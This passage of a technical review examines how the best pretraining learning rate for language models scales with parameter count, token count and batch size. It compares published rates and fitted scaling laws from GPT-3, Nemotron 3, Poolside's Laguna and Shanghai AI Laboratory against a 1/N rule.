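| Family | Growth in parameters | Fall in rate | Exponent | Effect of a factor-of-two error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1,400 | 10 | −0.32 | 0.10 |
| Trinity, Muon | 67 | 1.25 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| Trinity, AdamW | 67 | 1.5 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
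| Baselines in *Training nGPT* | 30 | 1.8 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Nemotron 3 | 17 | 4 | −0.49 | 0.24 |
| Apertus, original rates | 8.8 | 11 | −1.11 | 0.32 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8.8 | 5.5 | −0.79 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4, Flash to Pro | 5.6 | 1.35 | −0.17 | 0.40 |

Errors of a factor of two are plausible, as Apertus shows, so the families that cover a narrow range are weak evidence by themselves. GPT-3 and Trinity cover the widest ranges, and an error of this size would not bring the exponent for either one near −1.

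### Which parameters to count

The relevant N in the one-step argument is the total parameter count, because the optimiser moves every expert, not only those a particular token uses. Nemotron 3 Super routes each token to 22 of 512 experts. With 25 million tokens in a batch, the average expert receives about 1.1 million tokens per step, so nearly all parameters should get a gradient.

Counting active rather than total parameters makes little difference within a model family, because both counts grow together. It changes the exponent from −0.49 to −0.51 for Nemotron 3 and from −0.17 to −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4. The choice matters more when a mixture of experts is compared with an ordinary model, in which every parameter is active. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026) used a rate of 0.0008 for Nemotron-H, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters, and 0.001 for Nemotron 3 Nano. Nano, which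 has the higher rate, is the larger model by total parameters but the smaller by active parameters. Its batch was also four times as large, which could explain the difference in rates without any effect of model size.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is harder still to classify. It activates 8 billion parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when generating text. Besides its 552 billion main parameters, it has 196 billion in Engram, a memory made of lookup tables. Its rate is 4% lower than that of V4-Flash, and the exponent between the two models depends on the count:

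| Count for V4.1-Flash | Count for V4-Flash | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 748B, including Engram | 284B | −0.04 |
| 552B, main parameters | 284B | −0.06 |
| 16B, active when generating | 13B | −0.18 |
| 8B, active when reading | 13B | +0.08 |

The Engram parameters, about a quarter of the total, also train at five times the main rate, or 1.3 × 10⁻³. The higher rate fits the width analysis, because lookup tables work like embeddings and can take larger steps than hidden matrices.

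Width can be ambiguous too. Nemotron 3 Super compresses each token from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 before the experts process it, whereas Nano's experts receive all 2,688. A 1/fan-in rule would therefore raise the learning rate for each expert's first matrix 2.6-fold from Nano to Super, but NVIDIA more than halved the overall rate. A single rate has to suit every layer, so layers other than the experts may limit it.

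### Chosen rates, best rates and limits

The learning rate that engineers chose for a published run may not be the best one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* cites earlier findings that larger models need smaller rates, and does not present its eight rates as the results of separate searches. *Tensor Programs V* later reported a lower loss for a tuned version of the 6.7-billion-parameter model, though other settings also differed.

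The sample is also selective. Xu, Turki and colleagues note that developers offer the most capable models only through proprietary interfaces, and that even the strongest open models usually come without their training recipes. These comparisons therefore omit the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose engineers may scale the learning rate differently.

Published runs seldom show the highest learning rate a model could tolerate, but Nemotron 3 Ultra may have come close to it. Its loss diverged twice, first at about 8 trillion tokens, which NVIDIA traced to reduced numerical precision in the output layer's gradients and fixed by restoring full precision. The second divergence came at about 16 trillion tokens, with the learning rate still at its peak of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The engineers went back to a checkpoint at 15 trillion tokens and began lowering the rate immediately, which eased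 the problem. They also shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

This suggests that the peak rate became too high for Ultra late in training, after working for trillions of tokens. But it is weak evidence for a limit set by N, because NVIDIA never found the cause and the model had other problems. By 12 trillion tokens, the busiest expert in the first layer with experts was receiving about 12 times the average load, and activations in early layers had begun to spike.

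The published rates are strong evidence against 1/N as a rule for choosing the learning rate, but they cannot exclude a stability ceiling proportional to 1/N, because small models might train far below their ceilings. If the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model was exactly at such a ceiling, the 125-million-parameter model could have trained at rates up to 0.084, which is 140 times the rate OpenAI gave it. The stability tests of Wortsman and colleagues are better evidence on whether the ceiling follows 1/N.

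## Fitted laws for the best learning rate as models and datasets grow

Researchers have to train the same model many times at different learning rates to find the best one, which may differ from the rate engineers chose for a published run. Several groups have done this for a range of model sizes N and token counts D and fitted formulas to the results. These formulas separate the effects of N and D, which are usually hard to tell apart in published runs because larger models tend to be trained on more tokens.

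### How researchers fit a law

At each combination of N and D, researchers train with several learning rates. If they plot the final loss against log η, the points form a shallow valley close to a parabola. The bottom of a fitted parabola gives the best rate η*, even if it lies between two tested rates. They then fit a power law to all the valley bottoms:

η* = C × Nᵇ × Dᶜ

Here C is a constant. Taking logarithms makes the formula linear, so ordinary regression can estimate the exponents b and c. The exponent b describes how the best learning rate changes with model size when the amount of training data is fixed, which is the closest quantity to the one the 1/N rule predicts.

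A full grid of runs takes a lot of compute, which the warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule reduces. This schedule holds the learning rate constant after warmup and lowers it only near the end. Instead of training several shorter runs separately, engineers can save the model at various points in the constant phase of one long run and run a short decay from each. Some groups also extrapolate the loss to longer runs, using the formula L(D) = L₀ + A × D^(−γ).

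Because the loss changes little near the best learning rate, the best rate is harder to measure than the best loss. When *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) repeated its fits with five learning rates instead of eight, the estimate of the best rate moved by up to 4% on average, while the estimated loss changed by only about 0.001. Such errors are small enough to ignore in practice, but they make the fitted exponents less certain. If model sizes span a sevenfold range, a 10% error in the best rate at one end changes the exponent b by about 0.05.

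### The first laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, offered a rule of thumb in which the rate falls with the logarithm of N:

η ≈ 0.003239 − 0.0001395 ln N

This law gives a learning rate of 0.00035 for a billion parameters and reaches zero at about 12 billion, so it cannot apply to larger models. *DeepSeek LLM* (2024) instead fitted the best learning rate as a power of total computation, with an exponent of −0.125, and also let the batch size grow with computation. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters N times the dataset size D. If N and D grow in proportion, computation grows as N², and the best learning rate scales as N^−0.25.

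Later laws treat N and D separately. Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, found η* ∝ N^(−0.23) D^(−0.32) for AdamW. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, tuned the batch size together with the learning rate. Their Step Law is η* ∝ N^(−0.713) D^(0.307), with a best batch size proportional to D^(0.571). As the number of tokens grows, the best rate rises under the Step Law but falls under the first law, mainly because the batch size also grows in the Step Law.

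### Poolside's law and Laguna XS.2

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) shows how a company used such a law to set the rate for a production model. Its engineers trained mixture-of-experts models of four sizes, from 2 to 16 billion total parameters, or 0.3 to 2.2 billion active ones. They tried six learning rates between 0.00008 and 0.006 and five token budgets from 30 to 480 billion, always with batches of about 8 million tokens. They extrapolated the losses to 960 billion tokens and left out parabolas that were too flat to locate a minimum. The fit was

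η* = 10^4.488 × N^(−0.4639) × D^(−0.2661)

where N counts active parameters.

Laguna XS.2 has 3 billion active parameters and trained on about 30 trillion tokens. The calculation goes as follows:

1. N^(−0.4639) is 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ and D^(−0.2661) is 2.6 × 10⁻⁴.
2. Multiplying both by 10^4.488, or about 30,800, gives a rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for batches of 8 million tokens.
3. XS.2 used batches of 24 million tokens. Under the square-root rule for batch size, the rate rises by √3, to 5.5 × 10⁻⁴.

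The engineers used 5 × 10⁻⁴ to leave a small safety margin. The model trained successfully, but one run at one rate can't show that the rate was the best. XS.2 also saw about 60 times as many tokens as the longest run in the sweep, so the prediction extrapolates a long way in D. Over that distance, an error of 0.05 in the token exponent would change the prediction by about 23%.

Poolside also applied the law to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which has 32.6 billion active parameters. The law gives a learning rate of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, and Moonshot used 2 × 10⁻⁴. The two models differ in data, schedule and other details, and Poolside calls the comparison only suggestive. Still, a 1/N rule starting from XS.2 would give Kimi K2 a rate of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, less than a quarter of the rate Moonshot used.

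Poolside uses Muon with updates rescaled to Adam's size. For this optimiser at fixed depth, the width theory predicts a learning rate that falls as N^(−1/4), which is less steep than the fitted exponent of −0.46. Growth in depth could explain the difference. If depth L grows in proportion to width n and the updates of all layers simply add up, the rate must fall as 1/(L√n), which is N^(−1/2).

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's law and its comparison with μP

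Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted a law for AdamW at Shanghai AI Laboratory. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion total parameters on about 120 billion tokens, with batches of 4 million tokens, and kept the rate constant after warmup. After extrapolating the losses to 220 billion tokens, they found

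η* ∝ N^(−0.2219) × D^(−0.3509)

with N counting all parameters. Doubling the model divides the best rate by 1.17, and doubling the data divides it by 1.28. The loss extrapolation held up well in a later test. From the first 120 billion tokens of a run with a 4-billion-parameter model, it predicted a loss of 2.066 at 500 billion tokens, and the measured loss was 2.070.

They then compared this law with μP, the set of width rules that lets engineers copy settings from a small model to a larger one. For μP, they searched for the best learning rate and initial weight size on models with 2 billion parameters, then transferred the results to models with 4 and 12 billion, with added rules for depth, weight decay and training length. For the fitted law, they used the standard initialisation and the same learning rate for all parameters. They trained each target model on 500 billion tokens.

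At both sizes, the models trained with the fitted rate scored higher than the μP models on MMLU and CMMLU, multiple-choice tests of knowledge in English and Chinese. The 4-billion-parameter models also went through a final decay phase of 100 billion tokens, after which the model with the fitted rate scored 43.5% on MMLU, against 42.2% for μP, and 42.8% on CMMLU, against 40.6%.

This result is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence against the 1/n exponent. The width only doubled between the small model and the 12-billion-parameter target, so μP's width rule halved the hidden-layer rate. The fitted law divides the rate by 1.5 for the same growth in N. The recipes also differed in their initial weights and in how they treated depth, and the μP recipe lowered the rate as 1/√D, which is steeper than the fitted D^(−0.35).

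The results of a further experiment agree with the width theory better than the headline exponent does. Zhou and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each of four parameter groups, one after another. The table gives the rates in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Parameters | 550M model | 4B model | Rate divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and normalisation | 10.5 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Output layer | 6.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
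| Router and experts | 7.6 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Embeddings | 19.5 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| One rate for everything | 8.8 | 5.6 | 1.6 |

The width tripled between these two models, and the best learning rate for the attention group fell 2.8-fold, close to the threefold drop that a 1/n rule predicts. The best rate for the experts fell much less. The experts hold most of the parameters, and their inner width was 768 in every model, so only one dimension of their matrices grew. This may explain why the exponent for a single shared rate is only −0.22.

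These rates are uncertain, however, because the best embedding rate jumped up and down between sizes, and depth grew from 3 to 18 layers along with width. The separate rates also hardly helped in a test at 4 billion parameters, where their loss differed from the single rate's by at most 0.01 in the middle and later parts of training. Zhou and colleagues credit newer architectures, especially the normalisation of queries and keys, for making a single rate adequate. When they left out that normalisation in their analysis, attention scores again grew with width.

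### Why longer training lowers the best rate

The cleanest measurement of the token effect comes from *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*. The paper uses MuonH, a variant of Muon that rescales each hidden weight matrix to a fixed size after every step, so that the weights stay on a sphere in a high-dimensional space (a hypersphere). In a 208-million-parameter model with a fixed batch size, the best rate fell steadily as the run got longer:

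| Training tokens | Best rate |
|---|---|
| 10.4B | 0.0152 |
| 20.8B | 0.0121 |
| 41.6B | 0.0096 |
| 83.2B | 0.0077 |
| 166.4B | 0.0064 |

The fitted exponent is −0.32, the same as Bjorck and colleagues found for AdamW. The paper predicted each row from the others with an average error of 1.5%. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) applied this result. It tuned its larger model on 1 billion tokens, then multiplied the learning rates by 0.7, or about 3^(−0.32), for the full run of 3 billion.

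Theorists have no accepted derivation of this exponent, but a simple trade-off explains its sign. A high rate moves the weights quickly towards a good solution and then leaves them jittering around it, because each batch gives a noisy gradient. Suppose that after T steps the loss exceeds its minimum by

a/(ηT) + bη

where a and b are constants. The first term is the progress still to be made, and the second is the error from jitter. The sum is smallest at η = √(a/(bT)). With a = b = 1, the best rate for 100 steps is 0.1, which leaves an excess loss of 0.2. For 10,000 steps it is 0.01, with an excess of 0.02. Keeping the rate at 0.1 for the longer run would leave an excess of 0.101, nearly all of it from jitter.

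This example gives an exponent of −1/2 in T. If progress is slower, with a first term of a/√(ηT), the exponent becomes −1/3, which is close to the measured values. The match is only illustrative, since other powers give other exponents. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduces the jitter, but the best rate still falls as T grows in runs that end with such a decay.

Zhou and colleagues suggest another reason why their exponent for D is steeper than the one for N. In their models, internal quantities such as attention scores changed much more during training than between models of different widths.

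The 1/N argument is only about whether the next step lowers the loss, so it doesn't take the length of the run into account. A learning rate can be small enough to lower the loss at the start of training and still be too high for a long run, because of the residual jitter it causes.

### Ten times more parameters

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* also increased width and depth together, from 208 million to 3.9 billion parameters, and trained every model on 10.4 billion tokens. Without a correction for depth, the best learning rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008, an exponent of −0.24 in the parameter count N.

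Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, directly measured the combined effect of growing the model and the dataset. They trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, in small batches of 65,536 tokens. The best learning rate scaled as the number of non-embedding parameters to the power −0.52 for AdamW and about −0.42 for Muon.

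The table shows the factor by which each law divides the best learning rate when N grows tenfold. In the last column, D also grows tenfold.

| Law | Optimiser | D fixed | D grows with N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N rule | sign-like | 10 | 10 |
| N^(−1/2), from 1/width at fixed depth | Adam | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Poolside | Muon | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues | AdamW | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Bjorck and colleagues | AdamW | 1.7 | 3.5 |
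| Hypersphere study, no depth correction | MuonH | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Step Law, batch size tuned | AdamW | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| *DeepSeek LLM*, batch size tuned | AdamW | – | 1.8 |
| Ferbach and colleagues | AdamW | – | 3.3 |
| Ferbach and colleagues | Muon | – | 2.6 |

No law comes close to dividing the rate by 10 in either column. The Step Law comes closest to the 1/N rule when D is fixed. Poolside's law comes closest when data and parameters grow together, but more than a third of its combined exponent of −0.73 comes from the extra tokens.

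Several entries in the last column are close to 3.2, the value for N^(−1/2), but this agreement with the width theory is largely accidental. The theory assumes a fixed number of steps, so it should be compared with the column for fixed D, where three of the laws give only 1.7. In the law of Zhou and colleagues, about 60% of the combined exponent comes from the longer training. Fitting only their best rates for models trained on proportionally more data would give an exponent in N of −0.57 instead of −0.22.

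### Why the exponents disagree

**Batch size.** While noise dominates, the useful share of an Adam-like step grows roughly as √B. A run on D tokens has D/B steps, so the total useful movement is proportional to

η × √B × D/B = ηD/√B

The random parts of the steps partly cancel, and their squares add up to about η²D/B. Both quantities stay the same if η grows as √B, which is the square-root rule. The rule stops applying once batches are so large that noise no longer matters.

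*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* tested batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens and found that the best learning rate grew as batch size to the power 0.56, slightly above the square-root rule's 0.5. The best rate tripled over this eightfold range, from 0.0050 to 0.0156, while the best loss changed by less than 0.005. A law fitted without controlling for batch size could therefore easily give the wrong exponent for N or D.

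The square-root rule explains part of the disagreement about tokens. In the Step Law, the batch size B grows as D^(0.571), which under this rule raises the best rate by a factor of D^(0.286). Removing this effect lowers the token exponent from +0.307 to +0.02, still above the −0.27 to −0.35 of the laws with fixed batches. The remaining gap could come from a batch-size effect stronger than the square-root rule, since the corrected exponent would be −0.26 if the best rate grew in direct proportion to B.

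We can also apply the correction in the other direction. If D grows with N and the batch size follows the Step Law, Poolside's combined exponent changes from −0.73 to −0.44, and that of Zhou and colleagues from −0.57 to −0.29. Both are then closer to the Step Law's −0.41 and the −0.25 of *DeepSeek LLM*. Growing batches therefore offset much of the decline in the best learning rate that longer training would otherwise cause.

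Batch size can't explain why the Step Law's exponent for N is so much steeper than the others. The law's best batch size depends only on D, so models trained on the same number of tokens have the same batch size.

The fitted exponent depends partly on which parameters are counted. Poolside counts active parameters, while Zhou and colleagues count all of them. Measured against active parameters, Zhou and colleagues' best rates fall with an exponent of about −0.27 instead of −0.22, which closes a small part of the gap with Poolside's −0.46. In small models, excluding the embeddings moves the exponent closer to zero, because the other parameters grow faster than the total. Over the range of Ferbach and colleagues' main list of models, 186 million to 2.6 billion parameters, an exponent of −0.52 in non-embedding parameters corresponds to about −0.63 in total parameters.

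*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* added experts to a model of fixed width, raising the total from 208 million to 3.3 billion parameters while keeping 208 million active. The best learning rate fell from 0.0163 to 0.0115, a factor of 1.4, which gives an exponent of −0.13 in the total parameter count. The 1/N rule would have divided the rate by 16. This is strong evidence that the number of parameters alone has little effect on the best rate, at least for this optimiser.

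Models with the same N can differ in width and depth. In the hypersphere experiment, the best rate halved when width and depth both tripled. With a depth correction based on Depth-μP, the best base rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 at every size. The exponent of −0.24 thus reflects depth more than width, so a family of models that grew only wider might give a different value.

Zhou and colleagues measured the loss while the learning rate was still constant, whereas Poolside measured it after a decay over the last 30% of training. Decay removes much of the jitter left by a high rate, so we expect long runs without decay to need lower rates. This may be why the best rate falls faster with the number of training tokens in Zhou and colleagues' law, with an exponent of −0.35 against Poolside's −0.27.

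The best peak learning rate also depends on the decay schedule. Poolside tested architecture changes on a model with 2.3 billion active parameters and 335 billion tokens, using a cosine schedule and a peak rate of 0.002. Poolside's WSD law gives 0.0012 for the same model. A cosine schedule spends much less time near its peak, so the peak can be higher. Mixing the two schedules in one fit would therefore distort the exponents.

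### Best rates above the power law

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, tested whether a power law is the right formula. They trained 12-layer models of six widths, with 22 to 707 million parameters, on 5 to 100 billion tokens. They kept the batch size (about half a million tokens), the weight decay and the embedding layer's learning rate fixed. On logarithmic axes, the best rates first followed a straight line, as a power law predicts, and then curved upwards. At larger N and D, the best rate declined more slowly than an extrapolation from smaller runs suggests.

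They explain the curve with the effective learning rate, which is roughly the size of a step relative to the size of the weights. They compute it by rescaling the weights to length 1 before and after a step and measuring the distance between the two. The best effective rate followed a straight line much more closely than the best η did.

The effective rate is proportional to the learning rate η at first and to √η once the weights have settled at a stable size, as in the weight-decay analysis of Kosson and colleagues. Settling takes about 1/(2ηλ) steps, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. Halving the effective rate therefore requires dividing η by two before the weights settle and by four afterwards.

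With λ = 0.1, the weights take about 5,000 steps to settle at η = 0.001. At η = 0.000015, the lowest rate in the sweep, they take about 330,000 steps, which is longer than the longest run. As the best η falls, more of the training happens before the weights settle, so η needs to fall less for the same change in effective rate. This produces the upward curve.

The explanation is more convincing for larger models trained for the same number of steps than for longer runs. A run of T steps contains 2ηλT settling times, and if η falls only as T^(−0.35), this number grows with T. Longer runs would then spend a larger share of training with settled weights, which would bend the curve downwards. This mechanism produces the upward curve in D only if the best rate falls faster than 1/T.

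Other experiments support the emphasis on effective rates. Without weight decay, runs with different high values of η reached the same effective rate and nearly the same loss. Yang and colleagues also tried AdamH, a version of Adam that fixes the size of the weights and of each update, so that η controls the effective rate directly. With AdamH, the best effective rate for a 64-million-parameter model followed an almost perfect power law in D.

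Because of the curve, extrapolating from short runs can give a poor learning rate. In one test, the best rate for the 707-million-parameter model at 100 billion tokens was predicted from runs of the same model on 5 and 8 billion tokens. The ordinary power law gave a rate so low that making up the lost performance would have taken 17% more training. Fitting the effective rate instead reduced this to 1.2%. When the shorter runs added up to 38% of the full one, the extra training needed was 1.2% with the ordinary power law and 0.7% with the effective rate.

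The distinction also complicates the suggestion in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* that a token exponent of −0.32, found with both MuonH and AdamW, may be universal across optimisers. MuonH controls the effective rate directly, whereas AdamW's effective rate varies as √η once the weights have settled, so an exponent of −0.32 for AdamW's η would mean only −0.16 for its effective rate. Unless most of the AdamW training took place before the weights settled, the two experiments found the same exponent for different quantities.

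If the upward curve continues at larger scales, laws fitted to small runs overstate how fast the best learning rate falls, and the true exponents are even further from −1. The evidence for the curve only goes up to 707 million parameters and 100 billion tokens. Kimi K2's engineers chose a rate below Poolside's extrapolation, so there is no sign of the curve in that model, though their rate may not have been the best one.
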